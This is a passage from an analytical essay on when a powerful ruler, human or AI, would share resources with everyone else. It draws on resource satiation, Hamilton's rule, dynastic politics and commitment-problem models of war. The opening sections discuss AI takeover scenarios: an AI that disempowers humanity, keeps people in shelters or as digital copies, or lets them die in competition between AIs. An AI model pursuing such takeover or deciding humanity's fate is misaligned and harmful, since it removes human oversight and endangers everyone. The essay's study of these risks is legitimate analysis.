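We can use the sharing condition to calculate how weak the preference could be and still lead the ruler to share. We assign a value of 1 to everything the ruler owns and assume for now that losing a fraction of it reduces that value by the same fraction. Sparing the sunlight then has a C of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and with no returns and no danger, the ruler shares if wB is larger than that. Divided among eight billion people, this is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ per person. If the ruler's total wealth were scaled down to Arnault's fortune, this would be equivalent to valuing each human life at about a millionth of a cent.

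Human bodies alone would need even less power. Yudkowsky himself notes that each runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone alive. The Sun puts out nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent, although growing food and keeping people warm would take more power.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about this arithmetic than about how likely an AI is to care about people at all. Both accept that a mind with no concern for people would not spare them. So when sharing uses only a tiny part of a ruler's resources, w can be smaller, but it can't be zero. Ill will also matters more, because a tiny preference "one way or the other", as Christiano puts it, would decide the outcome. A ruler's mild dislike of outsiders hardly matters when sharing would use so much that the ruler would refuse anyway, but it can decide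 whether billions of people stay poor when sharing uses almost nothing.

A ruler who cares only slightly about people may also act on that concern in ways those people would not choose. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would take less, and storing them as digital copies might take only about a trillionth. An AI that cared only enough to give up that smallest share would store the copies.

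Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared a little about humans would help them only if it cared in the right way (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change it, much as a human conservationist might want to preserve nature but remove the mosquitoes. Or it might grant every wish anyone made, including a wish for the end of the world.

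This worry is weaker for a human ruler, who has the same basic needs as the outsiders and knows what pain and hunger are like. But rulers have often been sure they knew what was good for people. One who cares about outsiders' souls but not their health may build temples for all eight billion of them but provide no medicine. In that case w is positive for salvation and zero for medicine, and B should count only the benefits the ruler values.

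### Wants that can be filled

So far, a ruler who lost a fraction of all resources has lost the same fraction of value. That is true only if the ruler always wants more. Bostrom and colleagues call values *resource-satiable* if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. The desire for good dinners is resource-satiable because a person can eat only so many, but the desire to own as many stars as possible is not.

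Let R be the ruler's resources. For an unsatiable ruler, value rises in a straight line with R. For a satiable ruler, suppose that value is

**R / (R + k)**

where k is the amount that would leave the ruler half satisfied. As R grows, this gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Set k at 1 and R at 10¹¹, so the ruler has a hundred billion times what half-satisfaction requires. Earth's sunlight is then worth 45 units. Losing them lowers the ruler's value by about 45/R², or 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, which is a hundred billion times less than the unsatiable ruler loses. The same formulas give the cost of larger gifts.

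| What the ruler gives away | Share of value lost, unsatiable ruler | Share of value lost, satiable ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1% of everything | 1% | 10⁻¹³ |
| Half of everything | 50% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| All but an equal share among eight billion people | Over 99.9999999% | About 7% |

A satiable ruler could give away half of everything and lose less than an unsatiable ruler would by sparing the sunlight. But this depends heavily on k, because a limit on what rulers can want makes them generous only if they are already close to it. If the ruler's appetite is so large that k is also 10¹¹, they would lose about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value they have by sparing the sunlight, which is half of what an unsatiable ruler would lose.

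Bostrom and colleagues think most people's desire for wealth and power levels off fairly quickly. Most of us would rather be sure of controlling our own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They use this to argue for spreading the gains from superintelligence widely. Nobody yet knows who will end up with the gains, so agreeing in advance to share them works like insurance.

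Suppose ten contenders each have a one in ten chance of winning all 10¹¹ units. With k at 1, a satiable contender values the gamble at about 0.1 and a guaranteed tenth of the prize at almost 1. An unsatiable contender values the two equally, so has no reason to sign an agreement to share. Once someone has won, they no longer benefit from the insurance, though a satiable winner would still lose almost nothing by keeping the agreement.

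*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on improving the long-term future, makes a similar distinction between moral views in an essay co-written with Fin Moorhouse. On a linear view, each extra galaxy put to good use adds as much value as the one before. Our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, but if the ceiling is high enough, the view behaves like a linear one across all the resources anyone could ever control.

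MacAskill and Moorhouse are discussing what would be good rather than what rulers want, but a ruler might hold one of these views. An idealist could then find sharing a greater sacrifice than a glutton would. An idealist who wants to fill the universe with the best possible minds has a use for every star, even after a glutton would have run out of things to buy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that, on linear views, the very best uses of resources probably achieve far more than almost any others. Someone who believed this could see supporting eight billion ordinary comfortable lives as a waste of resources. The idealist does care about those lives, so w is above zero, but C is also high.

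Most people have both kinds of wants. Suppose a ruler cares mainly about comfort, which is satiable, and gives a weight of 0.01 to owning as much of the universe as possible. Once the ruler is comfortable, anything left over goes toward owning more, as Yudkowsky would predict. But sparing the sunlight reduces the ruler's satisfaction by only 0.01 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹². The ruler then has to weigh a faint wish for more stars against what may be an equally faint wish for other people to do well. I expect the wish for others to do well to win quite often, because the ruler would be giving up a tiny part of the total to save the outsiders from losing everything.

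### Attention and delay

Even a ruler with a galaxy has limited time and attention. Machines could do the planning and building, but the ruler would first have to think of giving the order. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to whatever else they are doing, even when acting would take few resources. It thinks an AI might fail to protect people for this reason, though an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might be better than we are at attending to small things. For this reason, along with impatience and competition, it estimates a chance of around 20% that an AI's slight concern for humans would not be enough to protect them. This figure is a guess, and it is about an AI rather than a human ruler.

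Suppose a ruler could do a million good deeds, each of which would take one minute to consider. Considering them all would take almost two years without sleep. The obvious solution is a general order, such as telling the machines to cure any disease they can for less than a billionth of the budget. That takes a minute too, but the ruler has to trust the machines to interpret it sensibly. Ending poverty or disease for everybody is also much harder to overlook than most good deeds, so lack of attention probably explains a ruler's failure to help one village better than a failure to help eight billion people.

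The loss from delay may be larger. According to Redwood Research, keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that starts later will reach slightly fewer of them. But the loss is well under a billionth of the total, and someone who plans over billions of years would hardly notice it.

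A month's delay would matter to an impatient ruler. One who values things 5% less for each year of waiting would lose about 0.4% of the value of all their plans, roughly nine million times what they would lose by giving up the sunlight. A more patient ruler would lose less by sharing, although patience made a ruler more dangerous when the choice was between taxing people and replacing them with machines.

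Human rulers have a special reason to be impatient, because they may die. If a 78-year-old ruler's laboratories are a few years from a treatment for ageing, moving even a tenth of the researchers to childhood diseases could delay the treatment until after the ruler's death. This conflict would end once the treatment worked. It would also be much milder if the ruler could build more laboratories, since helping the children would then require only a short wait for construction.

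Competition has a similar effect. Christiano points out that a few days make almost no difference to what a civilisation can eventually achieve, but could give one side in a race a much larger share of it. He thinks a struggle between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A human ruler in such a race would also have to treat time spent on clinics as an advantage to the other side.

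### Staying richer than everyone else

Some things are valuable only because other people have less of them. Economists call these *positional goods*. Examples include the best seat in a theatre and being the richest person in the world. A ruler who values this kind of standing loses some of it by sharing, even if the gift is a published recipe that uses up no resources.

Suppose a ruler's income is a million times the average outsider's, and a new technology could make every outsider ten times richer. The ruler's income would stay the same, but the ratio between the two would fall to 100,000. How much satisfaction the ruler loses depends on what the ruler cares about. If satisfaction is proportional to the ratio, it falls by 90%. If it is proportional to the number of zeros in the ratio, which drops from six to five, it falls by a sixth. If the ruler cares only about being the richest, it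 doesn't fall at all.

As the ruler gets richer, a gift of $77 matters less and less, but the loss of standing remains a problem because it depends on how much the outsiders gain. The larger B is, the larger this part of C becomes. Long life may be the most troubling case. A ruler who expects to live for a thousand years while everyone else dies at eighty would be something like a god to them. If everyone had the treatment, the ruler would lose that status and stand out only for being rich.

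Caring about standing resembles malice, but the two can lead to different choices. If an invention would double outsiders' incomes and triple the ruler's, a ruler who cares about standing would welcome it, while a malicious one may still object to the doubling. A ruler who cares about standing can also preserve the gap by growing richer along with everyone else, or by keeping a few things exclusive, such as a palace on the Moon, and sharing the rest. Being known as the person who ended disease would also bring standing, though that reward belongs in G.

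It is hard to say how many rulers would care enough about the gap to keep people poor. People tend to compare themselves with those around them, so an emperor may care more about outshining other emperors than about outshining farmers. I suspect concern for status would more often lead a ruler to withhold certain luxuries than basic medicine.

### A generous minimum or an equal share

All of these opportunity costs depend on how much the ruler would share. A minimum that gave everybody good health, a pleasant home and plenty of free time would be far better than what most people have now, but it would be a very small part of what could exist.

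MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of stars in the affectable universe at about 10²². If a ruler controlled them all, reserving the whole Sun for everyone on Earth would use one part in 10²². Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person two and a half galaxies, or more than a trillion stars. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects under superintelligent AI, uses a lower estimate of 4 billion reachable galaxies, which comes to half a galaxy each. Under either estimate, a ruler who shared equally would have to give up nearly everything. A little goodwill is enough for a ruler to reserve the Sun, but to share equally, a ruler would need to be either close to satiated or seriously committed to equality.

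The difference hardly matters to outsiders if their wants are satiable, because few people feel deprived for lack of a second galaxy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity could make life on a small share of resources about as good as that share allowed. But people could not grow into minds as powerful as those in charge, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. A small share would also run out sooner than a large one in the very distant future, after the stars have burned out.

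Shulman and Soares disagree about how much ordinary people would mind. Shulman thinks that most care far more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls the cosmos. Soares suspects that they would change their minds if they thought about it longer. Shulman is probably right about what people would say today. If so, the minimum would give them most of what they want while using almost none of the available resources, and a ruler could not justify refusing it by saying that it uses too much. This does not settle whether the division would be fair.

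Even the minimum takes few resources only while the number of people who receive it is limited. A population that uses all the sunlight reaching Earth would need the Sun's entire output after 31 more doublings. At one doubling every 35 years, that takes less than 1,100 years. Digital people who could copy themselves once a day would get there in a month. Bostrom and colleagues point out that today's systems of child support, in which the state helps any child whose parents can't provide, would collapse under such growth. As one remedy, they suggest requiring anyone who wants to create a new mind to first set aside enough to support it. Promising a good life to everyone alive would use a small, fixed amount of a ruler's resources, but promising the same to everyone who might ever be born or copied, without such a rule, could eventually use as much as an equal share.

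## Favour for relatives: what kin altruism does and does not predict

So far the ruler has given every outsider the same weight, w. But people care far more about some lives than others, and they usually care most about their own families. Evolutionary biology explains this well. Evolutionary theory predicts that people will rarely make large sacrifices for strangers, but it takes much more unusual conditions for the theory to predict that they will refuse to help strangers when they would lose nothing by helping.

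### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense. In the usual notation, which *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* sets out, such a gene spreads if

**rb > c**

The cost c is what the helper loses, and the benefit b is what the recipient gains. Biologists count both in *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring. The *relatedness* r measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene as the helper.

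| Recipient | r | Benefit needed if helping costs the helper one offspring | Benefit needed if helping costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.5 | More than 2 | Any |
| First cousin | 0.125 | More than 8 | Any |
| Stranger | About 0 | No benefit is large enough | The rule favours neither helping nor refusing |

It may seem odd that strangers have an r of about zero, since any two people have nearly all their DNA in common. But a gene can't become more common by making its carriers help everybody equally, because those without the gene then gain just as much. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give a formula that takes this into account. Let Q be the chance that helper and recipient both inherited a gene from the same ancestor, and let Q̄ be the same chance for two random members of the population. Then

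**r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)**

If Q̄ is 0.2 in an isolated village, a relative with a Q of 0.6 has an r of 0.5, and a typical neighbour with a Q of 0.2 has an r of zero. In a very large population, Q̄ is close to zero, so r is almost the same as Q.

Hamilton's rule has held up well in at least one demanding test. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes an experiment in which robots with artificial genomes evolved. The rule accurately predicted when altruism would appear, even though the robots broke several assumptions biologists usually make when applying it.

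### When help is free

Even in nature, giving can require very little sacrifice. A vampire bat starves after about two nights without food, and a bat that has fed well will sometimes regurgitate part of its meal for a hungry roost-mate. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman explain in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing* that the food matters much less to the full bat than to the starving one. The giver therefore loses little and the recipient gains a great deal, much as would happen if a ruler whose wants were nearly satisfied shared with others.

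A ruler with advanced technology could reduce the cost of helping to zero. Hamilton's rule then becomes rb > 0, which any positive r satisfies, so it favours helping a fourth cousin, with an r of about 0.002, as well as a daughter. If r is zero, both sides of the inequality are zero, and selection neither favours nor opposes helping. A ruler who felt only what the rule requires would therefore give strangers a w of zero.

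Favour for relatives gives a ruler reason to withhold benefits only if sharing them would take something from the relatives or strengthen their competitors. If building clinics would delay a new palace for the ruler's daughter, her disappointment adds to C. For a family of fifty with ordinary wants, this won't add much, because the machines can soon build both. It could add a great deal if the ruler had promised a star to every future descendant and the family kept doubling. Such a ruler might come to see outsiders as occupying property that belongs to the descendants.

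### When evolution favours harm

Relatedness can also be negative. If another animal is less likely than average to carry an animal's genes, harming it makes those genes more common. Biologists call an act *spite* if it lowers the fitness of both the attacker and the victim. In Hamilton's rule, the benefit b is then negative, and multiplying it by a negative r gives a positive number, which may be larger than the cost.

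Krupp and Maciejewski show how strong this effect can be when animals compete mainly with their neighbours. Their model has a fixed number of places for offspring, so whatever one animal loses, others gain. When competition is local, the right comparison is with the neighbours rather than the whole species. Suppose an animal attacks a non-relative, for whom Q is zero, while its neighbours are close kin with an average Q of 0.8. Then r is −0.8/0.2, or −4, and selection favours the attack even if the attacker loses nearly four times as much as the victim. If the neighbours' average is only 0.2, r is −0.25, and selection favours the attack only if the attacker loses less than a quarter of what the victim loses.

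Local competition can also cancel the usual favour for relatives. If the recipient and all the neighbours have a Q of 0.8, r is zero. Feeding one brother only takes places from other brothers, so selection doesn't favour any sacrifice.

Even a slightly negative relatedness (r) would matter for a ruler who can help at no cost, because it would give a otherwise indifferent ruler a reason to withhold help. Hamilton noticed that if the population average includes the animal itself, everyone else must fall a little below it. In a population of N, relatedness to the others is then −1/(N − 1), which is −0.1 among eleven animals and about minus one eight-billionth for a human being today. Several theorists inferred that animals in small populations might evolve to harm others indiscriminately, out of spite.

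*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) argues that this inference misclassifies the behaviour. The negative number obscures a gain to the attacker, whose own offspring face less competition. Harming others at random is therefore selfish. True spite requires the attacker to single out victims who are less closely related to it than the bystanders who benefit. In the paper's model, an animal that defends a much larger territory than it needs does so for the sake of its own offspring, and the best territory size halves if the population doubles.

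Outsiders are not safe merely because there are many of them. An animal that harms one neighbour in a large population gets only a tiny part of the benefit, but a ruler could hold back everyone outside the family with one order, and the family would collect everything this freed. Outsiders are protected by the fact that human life need not work like these models, in which one family's gain must be another's loss. Curing a child in Lagos takes nothing from the ruler's grandchildren if machines can always grow more food. If the population never stopped growing, the cure might take something from the ruler's descendants in the very long run. A ruler who cared about descendants that far ahead would then have a reason to limit how many descendants everyone else had.

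*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes clear examples of spite in nature as "extraordinarily rare", partly because it is hard to prove that an attacker won't benefit later. Harming others is also probably seldom the best way to help one's family. Bacteria provide some of the better evidence. *SPITE VERSUS CHEATS*, a study of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, reports that conditions favour spite most when competition is very local and the spiteful strain is neither rare nor dominant, because a rare strain has few relatives nearby to benefit and a dominant one has few victims left.

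Theory may allow slightly more spite than this. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* presents a model in which organisms can evolve to damage the environment of later generations at a cost to themselves, without choosing their victims. The result is theoretical, and it isn't needed to explain why a dictator neglects hospitals.

### From genes to motives

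Hamilton's rule concerns which genes spread, not how people decide to be kind. A rich man who wanted to leave as many copies of his genes as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could. Hardly anyone does this, and many people use contraception. Natural selection gave people desires for things such as sex, status and their children's company, which tended to spread genes in the past. People still pursue these things, whether or not doing so still spreads their genes.

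Many of these wants extend well beyond the family. Parents love unrelated adopted children, and people pay for surgery on elderly dogs. This is probably because tenderness responds to cues such as helplessness and a shared home, which used to be fairly reliable signs of kinship. Friendship and empathy also make people care about non-relatives.

Reciprocity can also lead animals to help non-relatives. Whitlock and colleagues point out that it follows a rule much like Hamilton's, in which giving benefits the giver overall if c/b is less than the chance that the giver will later receive the same benefit in return. Vampire bats, for example, feed kin and also unrelated roost-mates they have known for a long time. This works only if the giver is hungry on some later night when the bat it fed is still alive, full and able to remember the favour. Whitlock and colleagues conclude that these conditions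 seldom hold, which would explain why animals share food with relatives much more often than with non-relatives.

A ruler whose machines supply everything will never need help as a hungry bat does, so the chance of repayment is close to zero. But people often keep up a habit after the reason for it has gone, such as tipping waiters in cities they will never visit again. A ruler who grew up among people who returned favours may still enjoy doing them, so an r of zero is not good evidence that w is zero.

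Hamilton's rule is also too general to predict how rulers will behave. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general version of the rule applies to everything natural selection favours, including traits for which r (relatedness) is zero. Biologists therefore disagree about how much the rule explains. It covers generous and selfish animals equally well, so we can't use it to predict which kind of person will end up in charge.

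### What rulers do for their own people

Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, came from the remote town of Gbadolite. He gave it a palace complex that cost $100 million, an airport that could handle Concorde, and the best water, electricity and medical services in the country. *Regional Favoritism* (Hodler and Raschky, 2014) used satellite images of the world at night to investigate how common such favouritism is. Brighter lights usually mean more economic activity, and governments can't easily falsify the images.

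"Regional Favoritism" followed 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009 and compared each region's night-time light while a leader born there was in office with its light at other times. It accounted for changes that affected a whole country in a given year. It also examined regions just before and just after their leader's time in power, to check whether thriving regions were simply producing more leaders. On average, being the leader's birthplace made a region about 4% brighter and raised its output by about 1%.

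The effect varies widely around the average. Hodler and Raschky estimate that in countries with weak political institutions, the leader's home region became about 30% brighter and 9% richer. Favouritism took a few years to appear, grew faster after about twelve years in office, and ended when the leader left. Oil income and foreign aid increased it only in countries with weak institutions. In a paper also called *Regional Favoritism*, Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026) repeated the test with new data on lights and birthplaces, covering many more countries and years, and found the same pattern.

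Few people in a leader's birth region are close relatives of the leader, so Hamilton's rule can't directly explain much of the favouritism shown to that region. Family ties do seem to play a part, since favouritism was more common in countries where such ties are strong. The leader may also be fond of the place or need its support. *Appointed Public Officials and Local Favoritism* (Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca, 2017) provides some evidence of fondness. It found that employment grew faster in the home towns of German state ministers than in comparable towns. Because ministers are appointed, the paper considers attachment to home a better explanation than a search for votes.

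This is mildly encouraging for outsiders, since it suggests that goodwill can extend to a whole region of people who are mostly not kin. That goodwill may still stop at the region's border or exclude migrants, as it largely does in the Gulf monarchies. The leaders in these studies were also dividing limited budgets, so we can't tell from Gbadolite whether Mobutu would have refused electricity to the rest of Zaire if supplying it had cost him nothing.

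Leaders also pass power itself to their families. Jason Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) covers 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs, and identifies 22 cases in which a son might have inherited power. In seven of them, the ruler had come to power before the ruling party existed. Five of those seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen cases, the party existed before the ruler took power, and only three sons succeeded their fathers.

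If love for one's children fully explained hereditary succession, the age of the party shouldn't matter so much. Brownlee was testing the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that a ruler's supporters also want his son to succeed him, because they fear a fight over the succession. Where a party had chosen a leader before, its members had another way to avoid that fight. Rulers may also have political reasons for promoting their children. Tolstrup and Ambrosio (2025) found that autocrats in the former Soviet Union often promoted their children even though hereditary succession seldom followed. They think rulers do this partly to control the ruling coalition.

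Recent events fit these accounts only in part. In Azerbaijan, where Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father in 2003, the president's wife is now vice president. Global Voices' *Extending authoritarianism through dynasty in Azerbaijan* (2026) describes a government that is turning into a family business while the president is still in office. In Iran, an Assembly of Experts chooses the supreme leader, and it had already chosen Ali Khamenei, who was not his predecessor's son. By analogy with Brownlee's parties, this should have made hereditary succession less likely. But after an American and Israeli strike killed Khamenei in 2026, the Assembly chose his son Mojtaba. RFE/RL's *Mojtaba Khamenei Follows In Father's Footsteps As Iran's New Supreme Leader* reports that supporters valued his close ties to the security forces in wartime, which reflects much the same fear of disorder that Tullock described.

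According to the University of Sydney (2024), heads of government whose parent had also been a head of government were more common in democracies than in autocracies in 2024. Voters sometimes like a familiar name, so a family's power doesn't by itself show that a ruler imposed it.

### Dangerous relatives

A ruler's relatives can threaten him because they have the connections to take power and often a claim to it. Teodoro Obiang, who kept Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth within a small circle, took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle. The Council on Foreign Relations has since listed him among the African rulers who appear to be grooming a son to succeed them. Other rulers have faced plots by their brothers. Rafael Trujillo, dictator of the Dominican Republic, repeatedly sent one of his brothers abroad after a plot in the 1930s, and Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his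 brother Rifaat in 1983.

Egorov and Sonin (2005), in *The Killing Game*, model why such claims can be deadly. Two people fight over a throne, and the winner either kills or spares the loser. A spared loser will fight again in the next period. If the loser is killed, a new contender may arrive in the next period, and otherwise one will certainly arrive in the period after. Suppose a contender wins half of all fights. A ruler who spares the loser then has a 50% chance of losing the throne in the next period. Killing the loser reduces this risk to 10% if the chance of a new contender arriving in that period is 20%, but only to 45% if that chance is 90%.

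Killing is also risky, because a ruler who has executed rivals is more likely to be executed if another rival eventually wins. So executions make most sense when few people could take the loser's place. A general who seized power in a coup may face a challenge from any ambitious colonel, and shooting one leaves plenty of others. But a sultan's only rivals may be his brothers, sons and nephews, and he can hope to kill them all. Much as with the wasps and bacteria, the incentive to kill depends on the number of competitors for the prize rather than the size of the population.

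Ottoman history matches the model rather closely. Of the empire's 36 sultans, 16 abdicated or lost the throne to someone else, and 11 of those 16 died violently during the takeover or soon after. Egorov and Sonin report that Mehmed III had 16 of his brothers killed when he came to power in 1595. In 1808, Mustafa IV ordered the killing of the former sultan Selim and his own brother Mahmud, the other possible heirs. Mahmud escaped, took the throne and had Mustafa killed. In Venezuela, where strongmen seized power rather than inheriting it, rulers almost never killed possible successors.

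A ruler who feels secure may be more merciful. When Elizabeth took the Russian throne in 1741, she imprisoned the infant tsar Ivan VI but let him live. Catherine the Great overthrew her husband, Peter III, in 1762, and the men she sent to watch him soon killed him. Ivan's guards later killed him too, because they feared plotters would rescue him. Egorov and Sonin suggest that Elizabeth could safely spare a rival because she was the daughter of Peter the Great, whereas Catherine was a minor German noblewoman with no claim to the throne.

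These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. European monarchies were hereditary too, and far fewer of their kings died this way, so a small circle of heirs is not enough to produce a massacre. A settled rule about who inherits probably helps prevent killings, because a younger brother then has less hope of finding supporters. The model also leaves out affection. Ahmed I, the son of Mehmed III, refused to kill his brother Mustafa.

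Sons have usually been safer for a ruler than brothers, because a young heir has time to wait. Medicine that greatly extended life would weaken this advantage. A son of thirty may be content to wait for a father of seventy to die, but probably not for one who expects to live another thousand years. Such a ruler would also have less need of an heir, and might be wary of giving the same medicine to ambitious relatives.

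Kinship can raise both the ruler's goodwill toward someone and the danger of helping them. Suppose a medicine is worth 1,000 to whoever receives it, and losing power would be a loss of 1,000,000 to the ruler. The ruler gives a brother's welfare a weight of 0.5, so treating him is worth 500 to the ruler. But a healthy brother adds one in a thousand to the chance of a successful coup, an expected loss of 1,000, so the ruler refuses. A farmer's welfare has a weight of only 0.001, so treating the farmer is worth 1. If this adds only one in ten million to the chance of a coup, the expected loss is 0.1, and the ruler agrees, despite caring 500 times as much about the brother.

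## Why sharing can strengthen rivals

A technology that can help one farmer can usually help everybody. One farmer with good medicine is hardly a threat to a ruler, but a whole population that is healthy, rich and well educated may be able to choose a different ruler. To a ruler who wants to stay in power, that risk matters far more than the chance that paying for clinics might delay a new palace.

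Sharing benefits gives outsiders resources such as money, skills and free time. They can turn some of these into power, and with enough power they can remove the ruler or make the ruler do what they want. By this argument, a self-interested ruler will refuse to share whenever the expected loss, pL, is larger than what the ruler gains by sharing, even if C is zero.

A ruler may refuse to share the benefits of advanced technology even if the ruler and the outsiders know each other's aims and the outsiders only want good lives. Sharing can give the outsiders more power, and people with more power can demand more.

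### A bargain nobody can enforce

Political scientists worked out much of this reasoning by studying war. Because war is destructive, two states could both do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the division of land and money they expect a war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that would help both sides fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Without a court or police force above the two sides, a promise to keep the bargain gives little assurance.

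This can happen even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push too hard in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's, but everybody could see that a stronger Russia would be able to push harder and would gain by doing so. According to Fearon, the leaders of a declining state may fear the peace they will have to accept once their rival has grown, even if they don't expect an attack. He doesn't think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it probably made German leaders more willing to risk war.

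A ruler can have the same problem at home. Suppose the ruler and the outsiders divide an income of 100 units a year. A revolt would permanently cut that income to 80, all of which would go to the winner. If the outsiders have a 10% chance of winning, a revolt would bring them 8 units a year on average, so the ruler can keep the peace by giving them 8. The ruler would have to give them more if their chance of winning rose.

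| Outsiders' chance of winning a revolt | What they can demand | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 92 |
| 30% | 24 | 76 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 |

A ruler who releases a technology that raises the outsiders' chance from 10% to 50% loses 32 units a year, even if nobody ever revolts. L should therefore include a loss of bargaining power as well as the loss of the throne.

The outsiders could promise to keep accepting 8 in return for the technology. If it also gave them better health worth 50 units a year, they would be far better off on those terms and could pay the ruler a little for it. But once they were strong enough to get 40, they would have good reason to ask for that much, since most people want a fairer share when they can get one. Only the ruler could have held them to their promise, and the technology would have weakened the ruler's power to do so.

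The example uses the set-up of Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, who shows that bargains break down when power shifts by a large amount in a short time. Let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d the fraction of income that fighting destroys. A patient state will fight at once, before its rival grows, if

**Δ(1 − d) > d**

Here d is 0.2, so the threshold for Δ is 0.25. A ruler who couldn't prevent the outsiders' chance from rising to 50% would rather fight now, with a 90% chance of keeping 80 units (an expected 72), than keep 60 at peace afterwards. If their chance would rise only to 30%, the ruler would keep 76 by staying at peace, so peace would hold. Powell finds similar reasoning in models of coups and civil wars. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's version to a state that is close to building ASI, whose rivals may be tempted to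 attack while they still can.

Some things that states bargain over are sources of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland hand over some tiny islands, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. In later work, Fearon found that such bargaining needn't lead to war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. In that case, the weaker state gives up a little at a time. War becomes possible when one piece of land, such as the far side of a mountain range, brings a sudden jump in military advantage.

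Sharing in small steps can still leave a ruler worse off. In Fearon's model, the state that makes the concessions ends up no better off than if it had fought at the start, but it gives way because the alternative is war. A ruler who doesn't want to publish a design for a medicine machine can do nothing instead. That is far less damaging than a war, so a much smaller shift in power is enough to justify refusing. In the example, a rise to 30% isn't worth fighting over, but the ruler would still lose 16 units a year from it.

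### Gains that a rival can use

In a related debate, scholars of international relations argued at length over whether governments care more about *absolute gains* or *relative gains*. Suppose a trade deal would make one country 5% richer and its neighbour 10% richer. A government that cares about absolute gains will sign because its own country does better, but one that cares about relative gains may refuse because its neighbour gains more. Structural realists, who emphasise conflict between states, thought governments worried largely about relative gains, while neoliberal institutionalists, who are more hopeful about cooperation, thought they cared mainly about absolute ones.

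In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. A government may want only prosperity for its own people and still refuse a deal that would enrich both countries, because its neighbour could spend the extra money on an army. If war were too destructive for anyone to consider, the same government would accept the deal.

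A ruler who enjoys being far richer than everyone else has a reason to dislike outsiders' gains. Powell's argument suggests that a ruler without that preference might behave the same way. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses the border dispute between China and India to show that some goods are relative by nature, since only one country can hold a given piece of land. Control of a government is also relative, because the ruler and the outsiders can't both have the final say, even though they can both have a cure for cancer.

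Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) later disagreed about how much relative gains matter. Snidal argued that they obstruct cooperation much less when there are more than two competitors. Grieco replied that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realists' argument instead of answering it. If Snidal is right, a ruler has less to fear from outsiders who are split into thousands of groups than from outsiders who can act as one. Sharing a benefit that makes them all richer may be harmless, but sharing one that lets them organise could turn them into a single strong competitor.

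### Rulers who blocked railways

Rulers have turned down technology that would have made their countries richer. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain why with a model and five historical cases. They shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson for work that, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), helps explain why poor countries don't simply copy what rich ones do.

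In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler taxes the citizens and decides whether to adopt a technology that would raise their output. Adoption costs nothing, so the ruler's only reason to refuse is political. The citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that depends partly on luck. They have some reason to replace a ruler who refuses the technology, because any new ruler would adopt it. But adopting it makes the ruler easier to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the *political replacement effect*.

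Let α be the factor by which output grows, so that α = 1.1 means 10% growth. Let μ be the average cost of replacing a ruler who adopts the technology, as a share of output. If the ruler refuses, that cost is γ times as large, because nothing has disturbed the old order. The ruler adopts the technology if

**α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)**

The left side multiplies the ruler's chance of survival after adopting, ½ + μ, by α because there is more to tax. The right side is the ruler's chance of survival after refusing, which includes − (α − 1) because citizens are more likely to throw out a ruler who denies them a larger gain. Neither chance can fall below 0 or rise above 1. With α = 1.1 and γ = 3, the ruler's choice depends on μ as follows.

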